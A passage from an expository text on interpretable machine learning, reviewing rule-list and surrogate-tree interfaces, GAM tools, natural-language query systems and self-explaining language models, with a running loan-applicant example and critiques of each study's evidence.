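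Adding artificial cases made the lists more faithful but much longer, so Ming and colleagues add them gradually until the list is faithful enough or exceeds a limit such as 60 rules. On seven datasets, the lists agreed with neural networks and support vector machines (another hard-to-read type of classifier) on an average of 87% to 98% of cases.

The interface draws the list as a matrix, with one row per rule and one column per input. Suppose the lender decides with a random forest and extracts a rule list from it. For 1,000 applicants, the matrix might contain the following.

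| Rule | Late payment | High credit use | Under a year in job | Decision | Applicants | Agreement with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | | flag | 200 | 98% |
| 2 | | yes | yes | flag | 50 | 70% |
| 3 (everyone else) | | | | do not flag | 750 | 96% |

RuleMatrix gives each input its own column, so a reader can find every rule about credit use by looking down one column. It draws the cases to the left of the matrix as a stream that flows down past the rules. The stream narrows as each rule diverts the cases it decides, which shows that a rule applies only to the cases left over from the rules above.

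The last column helps readers find where the surrogate is wrong. The lender's list agrees with the forest on 95% of all applicants, but on only 70% of those under rule 2, including our applicant with high credit use and a new job. RuleMatrix prints this figure beside every rule and colours it green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80%, and red below 50%. A striped bar next to it shows how often the classifier was wrong on those cases. Readers need both measures because a rule can describe a classifier perfectly even when the classifier is mistaken.

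Every cell with a condition contains a small chart of the input's values, with the rule's range shaded. Pointing at the cell shows the condition in words, and clicking it opens a larger chart of the data. Readers can also enter their own case and see which rule decides it.

Filters hide rules that cover few cases or give uncertain predictions. If the lender hid rules that cover less than 6% of applicants, rule 2 would disappear, and our applicant would seem to belong to "everyone else". RuleMatrix reduces this risk by collapsing the hidden rules into a row that readers can expand.

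### RuleMatrix in use

Ming and colleagues demonstrated the interface on a neural network that predicts diabetes, using the records of 768 women. The 22 rules extracted from the network matched its predictions in 91% of cases. Rules 2 to 5 predicted "no diabetes" with near certainty, mostly for younger patients who were not severely overweight. Ming and colleagues then filtered the data to look for patients whom the network had wrongly classified as healthy. Among 62 patients who were over 32 and had no extreme values, the network's accuracy was only 56%, compared with 79% for all the training data.

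They added 31 repeated cases from this group and retrained the network. Its average accuracy on separate test patients rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct predictions among 192 patients. The gain is modest, and they had designed the tool themselves.

Nine other people, aged 22 to 30, tried the interface after a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice. They worked with 20 rules extracted from a diabetes network. The questions included which rule covered the most cases, where the network was most likely to be wrong, and what it would predict for a given patient. The nine got 120 of 126 answers right and took about 15 minutes. Some mistakes happened because people confused "29 < x" with "x < 29" in the written answer options.

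The study provides little evidence about doctors or financial analysts. Six of the nine participants were graduate students in computer science, and Ming and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully validated the method with experts in fields such as health care. Nobody received the same rules as a plain list, so the participants might have done just as well without the matrix. The answers to most questions were also visible on the screen, so the high score is evidence that people can read the display, but not that they would notice an unreasonable rule. Ming and colleagues say they have validated the display only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 inputs, but even that claim seems too broad, because the study used 20 rules and eight inputs.

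### Folding a tree

A matrix with 60 rows is still a lot to read. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) places a decision tree beside the rule table to help people navigate it. The tree approximates the classifier, and each leaf corresponds to one row of the table. Clicking a question in the tree collapses everything below it into a single leaf, which shortens the table. Users can also set how closely the tree should match the classifier's predictions with a slider, and the software prunes the tree accordingly.

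This was the trade-off for a neural network trained on credit-risk data from FICO. If every question has two answers, the number of nodes determines the number of rules.

| Maximum depth | Fidelity | Nodes | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.2% | 101 | 51 |
| 8 | 97.7% | 203 | 102 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 291 | 146 |
| 14 | 100% | 325 | 163 |

Accepting disagreement on about 6% of cases cuts the list by more than two thirds, to 51 rules, which is still too many to remember. Fidelity also appears to have been measured on the records used to train the tree. A deep enough tree can match almost any classifier on those records, so agreement on new applicants may be lower.

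Folding a branch changes the surrogate, because everyone in that branch now gets the same answer. Suppose someone folds the last question in the lender's tree, "Under a year in the job?". Of 1,000 applicants, 200 reach that question and 50 of them have a new job. The folded end point gives "do not flag" for all 200. The small tree still agrees with the full one on 95% of applicants, but it is wrong about our applicant and everyone else who has both high credit use and a new job. Readers can find the problem if they check the fidelity of that one row, which drops to 75%, but not if they look only at the overall figure.

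Di Castro and Bertini tested the interface on five people with extensive machine learning experience. All five could read the rules. Two spent almost an hour exploring the credit data, which is more time than most loan officers would have.

### Starting from one case

An overview isn't the best starting point for everyone. Shneiderman points out that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. A refused applicant is in a similar position, because she already knows which case she wants to see.

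*Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface that lets readers start with either the whole model or a single prediction. It displays GAMs, whose curves are the whole model, so it doesn't need a surrogate. One panel contains the curves, with a chart below each showing how common each value is. A second panel explains a single prediction by starting from the average and adding each input's contribution, largest first. The third is a table of all the records. When a reader selects a record, a dot appears on every curve, marking its position. Moving along a curve shows what the prediction would be at other values.

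The interface also makes it easy to compare cases. A model of house prices predicted $190,606 for one house and $188,620 for another. The first house's quality rating of 8 added $22,295 to its predicted price, while the second's rating of 6 subtracted $14,340, so the other inputs must have favoured the second house by about $34,600. Two similar predictions can have very different reasons, which you couldn't see from a list of prices.

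Hohman and colleagues observed 12 professional data scientists, half of whom had only a year of experience with machine learning. All of them answered every question about their models in 90-minute sessions. The least experienced preferred the explanations of single cases, the more experienced relied more on the curves, and the most experienced moved easily between the two. This suggests that non-experts should start with one case and see the whole model afterwards, but even the novices here worked with data for a living. At first, some participants thought the chart explaining a single case described the whole model. They understood the difference by the end of the session, but a loan applicant would have less time and nobody to ask.

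Participants in Hohman and colleagues' study relied on interaction so much that they couldn't imagine answering the questions without it, although people usually studied GAMs by leafing through printed curves. No group received printed curves for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the interaction helped. The researchers also noticed that participants quickly explained what they saw without first asking whether it was correct.

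### A permanent record for each model

Organisations often use separate tools to explain the same model, and the explanations can contradict one another. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one permanent record for each model and drawing every explanation from it. The record has five parts: the model's past inputs and outputs, a specification of the form the surrogate model may take, procedures for building and updating the surrogate, the surrogate itself, and documentation that lets outsiders check and maintain all of these.

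The surrogate has to agree with the model on every recorded case. If a new case breaks the agreement, the update procedure repairs the surrogate. This standard comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory must fit everything people have observed but needn't be true of what they can't observe.

Müller and colleagues built such a record for a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. The surrogate is a set of boxes, each of which gives a range for up to three measurements, such as shell size or weight, and assigns a class to any animal within those ranges. The software chooses the measurements using LIME, which slightly varies a case and estimates which inputs influenced the prediction. After 4,177 cases and 187 repairs, the surrogate had 20 boxes.

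Readers access this record through interfaces. The local interface returns the box for one animal, which is a short rule. The contrastive interface adds the nearest box with a different class, so the reader can see which measurements would have to change. The global interface draws a map of all the recorded animals and colours them by the measurements that mattered. Other people can add interfaces later without rebuilding the surrogate.

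The contrastive interface compares a box only with others that use the same combination of measurements. In this example, the 20 boxes are spread over 16 combinations, so at least 12 boxes have no other box to be compared with. Readers also can't use the boxes by hand, because LIME first has to determine which combination applies. The perfect agreement covers only recorded cases, and the network was right about only 64% of the animals in its validation data. Müller and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and did not test it on readers.

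A record like this also needs software that can serve it to different people. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) provides a blueprint with separate components for the screens, the explanations, the model and the data, plus a fifth that passes requests between them, controls access and keeps logs. The blueprint links each action on the screen to what the software must be able to do. To let a loan officer reopen last month's explanation, for example, the system must have stored which version of the model and data produced it. If she tries a different income, the answer should arrive within about a second so that the wait doesn't interrupt her thinking.

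Some explanation methods are far too slow to run on request, so Labarta and colleagues compute much of the material in advance in SemanticLens, their example system for image models. Users can search a map of a network's internal components and open a component to see which images activate it most. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that their blueprint hasn't been shown to help designers and that its effect on users' understanding still needs testing.

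### Simple or detailed displays

Most of the people in these tests had a background in computing or data analysis. In *Benefits and Trade-Offs of Different Model Representations in Decision Support Systems*, Gutiérrez, Ochoa and colleagues (2019) instead compared an intuitive, a compact and a detailed visualization for non-experts. The intuitive display suited easy and medium tasks. For hard tasks, people were better off with a richer display, even though it was more demanding to look at.

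This result favours interfaces that offer both displays, so the lender could show the simple one first and keep the detailed one a click away. But this helps only if people realise that their task is hard, and those who think they already understand the AI have no reason to ask for more detail. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people shown misleading highlights often felt that they understood the AI, although they predicted it hardly better than chance.

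Many systems don't let readers request more detail. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report that most explanations are still static. Interactive explanations most often let people ask for clarification or simulate a change.

### Detail that nobody opens

Even motivated users barely use some tools. Gamut could sort records by their similarity to a selected case, which might seem an obvious way to check a prediction. Hohman and colleagues were surprised that each participant used this feature only a couple of times.

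Hidden details can also matter in total when none matters alone. One participant noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a Gamut chart sometimes added up to a substantial part of the prediction. If thirty inputs each add $500 to the predicted price of a house, together they add $15,000, but a list of the "top five reasons" would include none of them. The lender could add a line for "all other inputs" that shows their total, and readers could open it if the total looked large.

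An interface takes time to learn. Shneiderman reports that people need 10 to 20 minutes to get used to complex treemaps, which are charts made of nested rectangles. Participants in the RuleMatrix study had 20 minutes of preparation. If such a tool saves a clerk ten seconds per application, the clerk makes up 20 minutes of learning after 120 applications. An applicant with one refusal never uses the tool enough to make up that time. Asking questions in ordinary language might spare her some of the learning, but she would still have to know what to ask.

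A lender should give a refused applicant the reason on the first screen or in a letter. If the reason comes from a surrogate model, the lender should also state there how reliable the surrogate is for cases like the applicant's. The other rules, and the data behind them, can be a click away, since she can understand her result without them.

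## Can people question a model in ordinary language?

An applicant who can type "Why was I refused?" doesn't have to learn how an interface works. Developers have built two kinds of systems that answer such questions. One turns the question into a formal query, runs it on the model or on stored explanations, and reports the result. The query can misrepresent the question, but anyone can rerun it and check the numbers. The other has a language model write the whole explanation, which may misrepresent the question and also contain wrong numbers.

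### From a question to a database query

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) presents a query system for a neural network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and living rooms, in photographs. For each photograph, a separate method first finds a small set of objects that is enough for the network to classify the scene as it does. The system stores these sets in a database.

One of their examples is the question "In living room, what objects appear with sculpture?" A language model first matches the question to one of 24 query templates, in this case the one for objects that occur together, and fills in "living room" and "sculpture". If the database has one row for each photograph and important object, the query could look like this:

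```
SELECT other.object, COUNT(*)
FROM objects AS anchor
JOIN objects AS other ON other.photo = anchor.photo
WHERE anchor.scene = 'living room'
  AND anchor.object = 'sculpture'
  AND other.object <> 'sculpture'
GROUP BY other.object
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
```

The query finds the living rooms in which a sculpture mattered and counts how often each other object mattered in the same photographs. The software checks that the query is valid and safe before running it. The counts were 12 photographs with a wall, 9 with a sofa, 8 with a cushion, 7 with a coffee table and 5 with a windowpane, followed by rarer objects. A second language model summarized these counts in prose, writing that sculptures most often appear with walls (80% of the time) and sofas (60%). The system also displayed three of the photographs with the important objects highlighted.

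The counts are correct, but the prose doesn't mention how few photographs they come from. If 12 photographs are 80%, the answer is based on only 15. The prose also doesn't mention that the database records only the objects that mattered to the network, not everything in the room, so someone who reads that sculptures appear with sofas 60% of the time could easily take it as a fact about living rooms.

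### When the system answers a different question

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the language model on 50,000 artificial pairs of questions and queries. On 500 new questions of the same types, its queries returned the right result 95.2% of the time. Without this training, the model scored 0.2%, while a simple program that looks for fixed keywords scored 74.4%.

The trained model did much worse on questions that people might really ask.

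| Questions | Right result |
|---|---|
| Familiar types | 95.2% |
| Familiar types with spelling mistakes | 79.6% |
| Familiar types with words left out | 42.6% |
| Unfamiliar wording or new types of query | 35.0% |
| Informal wording only | 12% |

The 300 unfamiliar questions included 34 informal ones, some of which began with "yo how many". With so few, the 12% is a rough figure, but loan applicants are more likely to write informally than to follow a template.

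Wrong queries rarely produced an error message. Of the queries for the 300 unfamiliar questions, 99.3% ran normally. When the language model had no suitable template, it used the closest one available. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation because the system doesn't crash, but a crash might be better for the person asking. Someone who wants to compare two kinds of rooms could get a plausible percentage about one of them and never learn that the system had answered a different question. The system also passed all 1,485 of its sanity checks, but these only test for errors such as percentages above 100.

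A lender could reduce this risk by printing the question the query actually answers, such as "Share of applicants with a late payment whom the model flagged", so that the applicant could compare it with what she meant. Nobody has tested whether users of GLARE would notice a mismatch, because Vasu and Mangannavar evaluated the system without users.

### Adding conditions to a question

A refused applicant often has conditions of her own. She may be able to pay off a credit card but not change how long she has been in her job. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that takes such conditions into account. Its interface is meant for developers, and users write their conditions in the programming language Python, not in ordinary language. But the tool shows what a formal query has to contain before a system can properly answer a question with such conditions.

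The tool works on decision trees. It turns each path through the tree into a list of inequalities, one for every question on the path. The user describes a person, F, and asks for a second, imaginary person, CE, who gets a different decision. Each condition the user sets is another inequality or equation, such as `CE.age >= F.age`, which means that age cannot decrease. A solver then discards every path that conflicts with the conditions and returns the rest. If the user wants the smallest change, the solver also looks for the closest CE on each remaining path.

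In one demonstration, the tree has two inputs, and F has a value of 1,100 for the first and 661 for the second.

| Condition | What CE needs for the other decision |
|---|---|
| None | Either a first input of at most 1,043.5 and a second of at most −55.5, or a first input above 466 and up to 1,004 with a second above −55.5 |
| The second input stays at 661 | A first input above 466 and up to 1,004 |
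| The first input stays at 1,100 | No answer |

The user withdrew the second condition before adding the third. "No answer" is useful here because it means no change to the second input alone would be enough, so an applicant who learned this would not waste months trying to change only that input.

The question doesn't have to describe a person fully either. State and colleagues give the example of a cup of water in a room at −10°C with a heater. A tree classifies the water as liquid if the room temperature and the heat added total between 0 and 100 degrees. Without the heater's setting, the tool can still calculate that the water is liquid if the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees. A loan officer could likewise ask about everyone without a late payment.

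The tool can also compare two versions of a model. State and colleagues simulated retraining a model by splitting a dataset about income in half and training one tree on each half. For one person, the first tree's prediction would change if capital gains rose above 5,095.5, but the second tree's threshold was 5,119. Someone who relied on the first answer and raised their capital gains to 5,100 would not change the second tree's prediction. A lender that tells applicants what to change should also say how long the advice is valid.

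These answers are exact if the tree makes the decisions. If the tree is a surrogate, "no answer" may only mean that the surrogate failed. On a German credit dataset, State and colleagues trained a separate small tree around each case. The trees' predictions matched the original model's 95% of the time, but the tool found a way to change the decision for only 65 of 100 people, probably because the artificial cases used to train some of the trees were so similar that they all received the same decision.

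A language model could translate "I can't change jobs" into a condition for this tool, so an applicant would never see the code. But it could mistranslate the sentence, as GLARE's model did with unfamiliar questions, and the solver would then give an exact answer to the wrong problem. State and colleagues say they still need to study how experts and lay people use the tool.

### When the language model writes the account

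In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) let a language model produce both the prediction and the explanation. They used data on 9,167 American high-school students to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses raise each student's chance of going to a four-year college.

They first fitted a statistical model and split each of its estimates into contributions, much as the earlier equation split an applicant's score. One student's estimate looks like this.

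| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average effect for all students | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| High mathematics score | −0.0409 |
| Below-average family socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Everything else | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 |

The courses are thus estimated to raise this student's chance of college by 21.5 percentage points. A large language model then turned each such list into a paragraph. Pan and colleagues trained a small language model on about 7,000 of these paragraphs until it could write a similar one from a student's characteristics alone. The small model runs on a laptop in about ten seconds, so a school doesn't have to send student records to anyone. But it generates its numbers without running the original statistical model, so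 they may be wrong.

Pan and colleagues therefore check every text in four ways:

1. The stated contributions, including "everything else", must add up to the stated estimate. The text must mention each cited characteristic with its value and contribution, and every number in the text must come from the list.
2. The cited characteristics should be the ones that matter. In simulations, Pan and colleagues know which ones do. With real students, they compare the citations with those of the statistical model.
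3. The recommendation should match the correct one in simulations and the statistical model's with real students.
4. The system should not recommend the courses to people whom they would harm.

The training texts had to pass the checks, and Pan and colleagues had faulty ones repaired. They did not repair what the small model wrote afterwards.

### What the checks can miss

The first check catches invented numbers and bad arithmetic, but it compares the text only with the small model's own list. Suppose the small model gets the sign for private school wrong and writes +0.0463. If "everything else" also changes from +0.0201 to −0.0725, the list still adds up to 0.2150, and every number in the text still comes from the list. The student would read that a private school raises the benefit, when in the statistical model it lowers it.

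Pan and colleagues (2026) cite an audit from the same year by Pratama and Tseng, in which language models explained credit scores from lists of contributions. Some of the explanations reversed the signs in those lists, even with carefully designed instructions.

On 1,834 students not used in training, 98.8% of the small model's texts passed the text check. Most of the failures were minor, such as a word that gave the wrong direction for a small contribution. The most important characteristic was the same in the text and the statistical model for 81% of the students.

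The recommendations were less reliable. The statistical model advised against the courses for 34 of these students, but the small model recommended them to all 1,834. The two models agreed 98.1% of the time, but any system that always recommended the courses would have matched the statistical model as often. Since only about 22 texts failed the check, at least a dozen of the 34 students must have been advised to take the courses in a text that passed.

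The statistical model may have been wrong about those 34. The simulations are clearer because the true effects are known. When the treatment helped 97% of people and the small model learned from a realistic statistical model, the small model recommended the treatment to everyone the treatment would harm, yet 99.8% of its texts passed the check. Most of these errors came from the statistical model, which had already recommended the treatment to 93% of those people. Pan and colleagues conclude that fluent writing is not evidence that an estimate is correct.

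In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, written explanations led the 85 participants, who were doctors and students, to overrely on the AI, following its output even when the available information showed that they should not. A parent who receives a well-written recommendation about a course is unlikely to do better than these trained readers, who had the X-ray in front of them. Pan and colleagues add that checking the text against its own numbers doesn't remove the danger. They didn't test how readers respond, so it is unknown whether a list of contributions beside the text would make people more careful.

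### Can a language model read a printed model?

A lender could also skip the training and the database, paste its model as text into a chat with a language model, and let applicants ask about it. This works only if the language model can interpret the text.

Agentic-imodels, a project from May 2026, tested this by having GPT-4o answer questions about a trained model from the model's text alone. On tests held back during development, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and TabPFN, a black-box model for tables of data, scored 0.17.

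Someone could ask several kinds of question about the lender's equation, s = −2.0 + 3.0·d + 0.6·l − 0.1·a. They could ask for a particular applicant's score, which is forward simulation. They could ask how much one more late payment adds, which a reader can answer from a single weight. Or they could ask how far debt must fall before the score drops below −1, which requires working backwards. For our applicant, who has a score of −0.3, debt would have to fall by more than 0.7/3.0, or about 0.23, of a year's income. A language model might answer the question about late payments correctly and still get this division wrong.

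The gap between 0.69 and 0.17 suggests that an equation gives a language model much more usable information than whatever text represents a black box. But 0.69 is not reassuring, since an equation is one of the simplest forms a model can take. A lender that wants reliable answers should have the chat system run the learned model for any calculation and use the language model only to interpret the question and phrase the reply.

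Such scores also can't replace tests on people unless someone has shown that the two rise and fall together. The same condition applies to simple counts of terms. A language model can process an equation with 42 factors, which hardly any applicant would try to work through. People also forget thresholds, as they did in the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, while a language model can use the full text throughout. If developers choose the form with the best score without checking that the score tracks human understanding, they may end up with a model that is easy for GPT-4o to read but hard for people.

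### What people wrongly infer from a correct explanation

Even an accurate answer can mislead someone who reads too much into it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees saw three correct explanations of one applicant's score and answered questions using only one explanation at a time.

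| Explanation | Wrong inference | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| How much each input raised or lowered the score | The sign shows whether increasing that input would help | 4 of 9 |
| The smallest changes that would give a better score | The inputs that have to change are the ones that mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Curves that show how the score would change with each input | The shape of the curve shows how important the input was | 9 of 9 |
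| The same curves | Other applicants have the same curves | 9 of 9 |

These inferences sound sensible, and some are true by luck. One interviewee reasoned that inputs with negative contributions must be too low and should go up. If the input is credit use, raising it would make things worse. The steepness of a curve is also a poor guide to how much an input contributed in a single case. The lender's score rises steeply with debt, but debt adds nothing to the score of an applicant who owes nothing. If high credit use is risky only for people in a new job, the curve for someone in a new job is wrong for everyone else.

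The interviewees read what was on the screen correctly, but when the explanation didn't contain the answer, almost none of them said so. Instead, they made up a rule. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because a reader who goes beyond them needs the technical details they were supposed to hide.

More information did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, some kept using their favourite for every question and treated the others as confirmation. They then used a chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question. One interviewee read how much each input had contributed but still insisted on judging importance from the curves. The chatbot had given the right answer without explaining what was wrong with the interviewee's earlier one. This evidence comes from only nine people, and the larger experiment that followed did not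 include an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

### Correcting the reader

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that works out what the person wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and then shows an explanation that can. For example, if someone looking at a curve asked which input mattered most, the chatbot would explain that the curve shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, so it can't be used to rank them. It would then display each input's contribution.

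The system is closer to GLARE than to the self-explaining model. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanations. The description of what each explanation can and cannot show comes from notes that the researchers wrote in advance.

An online experiment tested the chatbot with 316 people in six groups. Three groups saw contributions and three saw curves. For each type, one group got the explanation with a short note about what it meant, one used a limited chatbot that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and one used the full chatbot. Everyone looked at two applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each.

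All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Group | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

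People who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that had an answer. With contributions, they got 80.4% of these right, compared with 67.6% for people who had only the note. This suggests that they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" from a chatbot that so often told them an explanation was insufficient. Choosing that answer indiscriminately should have lowered their score on these questions.

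A lender would still probably see worse results than these. The test came right after the conversation, so it is unclear how much people would remember a week later. People with a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, so some of their advantage may come from the extra practice. The notes behind the chatbot covered the mistakes from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of mistakes. The chatbot might give worse replies to questions the researchers hadn't foreseen. Even after using the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

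Like the participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people don't seem to notice the problem. The groups' scores differed widely, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly.

A language model sorted the participants' questions and classed 77.5% of them as asking for something that the explanation on the screen couldn't provide. When the explanation showed contributions, the most common of these questions was what to change. A refused applicant is likely to ask the same thing, and a letter that lists only the reasons for the refusal leaves her to guess. In the experiment, pointing out an explanation's limits worked much less well than also supplying the missing explanation. The letter should therefore state a change that would lead to approval, rather than only warn that the list doesn't show which change would be enough.

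## Does the model's logic agree with what people know about the subject?

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, and one of these rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia, which is the opposite of what doctors would expect.

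The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die was true of the data, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

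### Why the project gave up its most accurate models

The project's neural networks predicted deaths better than any other method. On one dataset, they gave a patient who died a higher score than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody could see it by inspecting them.

The team could have fixed that one problem, for example by retraining the networks without the patients who had asthma or by removing asthma from the inputs. They were more worried about similar patterns that they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could change the weight for asthma from negative to positive,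 or to zero.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with terms for some pairs of inputs on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary for a general scientific audience, reports that the new model was at least as accurate as the best of the old networks. The model had also learned the asthma pattern and two others that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed this.

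### Editing a curve

A GAM adds up separate contributions, so an expert can change one and leave the others alone. According to Caruana and colleagues, a developer can repair the asthma term by deleting it, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 to a patient's score and everything else adds up to −2.1. The model predicts an 8.3% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the prediction is 10.9%. If an expert changes the term to +0.5, the prediction rises to 16.8%. Deleting the term is still wrong because it treats asthma as irrelevant. But the expert can't estimate the right value from the data, since most patients with asthma received intensive care, and has to find it elsewhere or guess.

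Testing the repaired model on more patients from the same hospitals would not help, because those patients got the same treatment and the repaired model would probably look slightly worse than the dangerous one. In a talk on health care, Caruana (2017) described a model that was trained on a million patients and had a near-perfect test score of 0.95. He said it was not safe to use, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

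Deleting a term may also leave part of the problem. The pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, both of which are more common in people with asthma. If a developer removes asthma and retrains the model, the curves for those inputs can reproduce part of the asthma pattern.

GAM Changer is a tool that lets experts make such edits without programming. They select part of a curve, then move it, smooth it or force it to rise, and see how the edit affects the model's accuracy. They can see how much the edit changed, but not whether it was right. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In that model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week, so they already receive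 regular care. An expert who didn't know this might take the drop in risk for a mistake and redraw the curve so that it keeps rising.

### Fixing the direction in advance

Experts can also state what they know before training. A monotonicity constraint requires that the prediction never fall, or never rise, as a given input increases. For an input that may only raise the risk, the condition is

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

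whenever cases x and x′ are identical except that x′ has a higher value for that input. In a GAM without pairs, this means that the input's curve must never go down.

Suppose the lender finds that 90 of 300 borrowers with one late payment defaulted (30%), but only 24 of 100 borrowers with two (24%). Without a constraint, a model that uses only this input would predict a lower risk after the second late payment. If the lender forbids this, the closest fit by squared error gives both groups their combined rate of 114 in 400, or 28.5%.

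The constraint's effect on accuracy depends on the reason for the dip. The second group has only 100 people, so the dip could easily be due to chance, in which case the constraint would improve predictions for new borrowers. But the dip could also be real, perhaps because the lender phones everyone after a second late payment and agrees on a new schedule. The constraint would then overstate the second group's risk by 4.5 percentage points and understate the first group's by 1.5.

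Constraints also rule out some misleading versions of a model, such as the one in which reminder letters seemed to lower a borrower's risk. But the lender still can't tell how to divide the effect between late payments and letters.

A doctor thinking of fever could easily choose the wrong constraint for a pneumonia model by requiring that the risk never fall as body temperature rises. In the model that Caruana and colleagues trained, the risk is low from 36°C to 40°C and much higher above 40.5°C, but it is also somewhat higher from 32°C to 36°C. The constraint would remove the extra risk for patients who arrive unusually cold, and readers would have no reason to suspect the omission because the resulting curve would look sensible.

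Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, tested whether monotonicity constraints make rules more acceptable to experts. They trained a rule learner with and without the constraints on two medical datasets, one on screening for dementia. The constraints stopped the learner from using, say, a good result on a memory test as a sign of dementia. Experts then said how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. On average, they preferred the rules learned with constraints, which were also at least as accurate. But the experts only stated their intentions, and the study can't show whether they would have rejected a rule that followed a mistaken constraint.

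Experts can also reduce a model's accuracy by choosing where to divide an input. In the 1990s, specialists split pneumonia patients' ages into ten bands, such as 69 to 72 and 73 to 75, and did the same for the other measurements. When Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on these bands instead of the exact values, its test score fell by about 0.01, which was most of its 0.014 advantage over logistic regression.

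### Choosing between equally accurate models

Sometimes a model can incorporate what people know about the subject without losing measured accuracy, because several models fit the data equally well. For example, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives two rule lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms. Both cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and none of the edible ones.

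The first list has 11 rules, nine of which use a single condition, such as a foul odour. The second has seven rules but 35 conditions in total, and one rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk. Because the second list doesn't use odour, someone identifying mushrooms from photographs would need it, though a person picking them in a forest would probably prefer to check the smell.

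The lender could choose in the same way among the many scorecards that FasterRisk produces. But if a loan officer picks the scorecard that matches her beliefs, and one of those beliefs is wrong, she can't detect the mistake from overall accuracy, which is the same for all the scorecards. She would have to compare the scorecards on the cases where they disagree.

### Adding causes

A constraint fixes the direction of an effect but doesn't establish that the effect exists. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) proposes that experts first draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Every variable that has causes gets its own GAM or short equation, which may use only that variable's direct causes as inputs. To predict the effects of a change, the software follows the arrows and recalculates each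 variable they lead to.

Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory where the size of a production batch affects both the number of workers and the energy used, but the number of workers has no effect on energy. Ordinary models still attributed much of the energy use to the number of workers, because large batches had more workers and used more energy. A manager who read one of those models, even a clearly written one, might cut staff to save electricity.

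The table shows the errors as a percentage of actual energy use. In the last column, Zapata Gonzalez set every batch to 300 units.

| Model | Error on new batches | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GAM with all variables | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| GAM with causal graph | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Equation with all variables | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Equation with causal graph | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All four models predict new batches well, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The advantage was much smaller on four other simulated datasets, where the typical error after a change was 105% for GAMs with a causal graph and 112% for those without. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%, so neither kind would be much use for decisions.

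These tests also used the correct graph, which nobody has in practice. If an expert forgets an arrow, the model can't use that cause, even if the data strongly support it. Zapata Gonzalez did not examine what happens when the graph is wrong, and acknowledges that people can't fully verify one. A graph might not have prevented the asthma problem either. None of the 46 inputs recorded intensive care, so a graph with an arrow from asthma to death would still have allowed the model to learn the same pattern.

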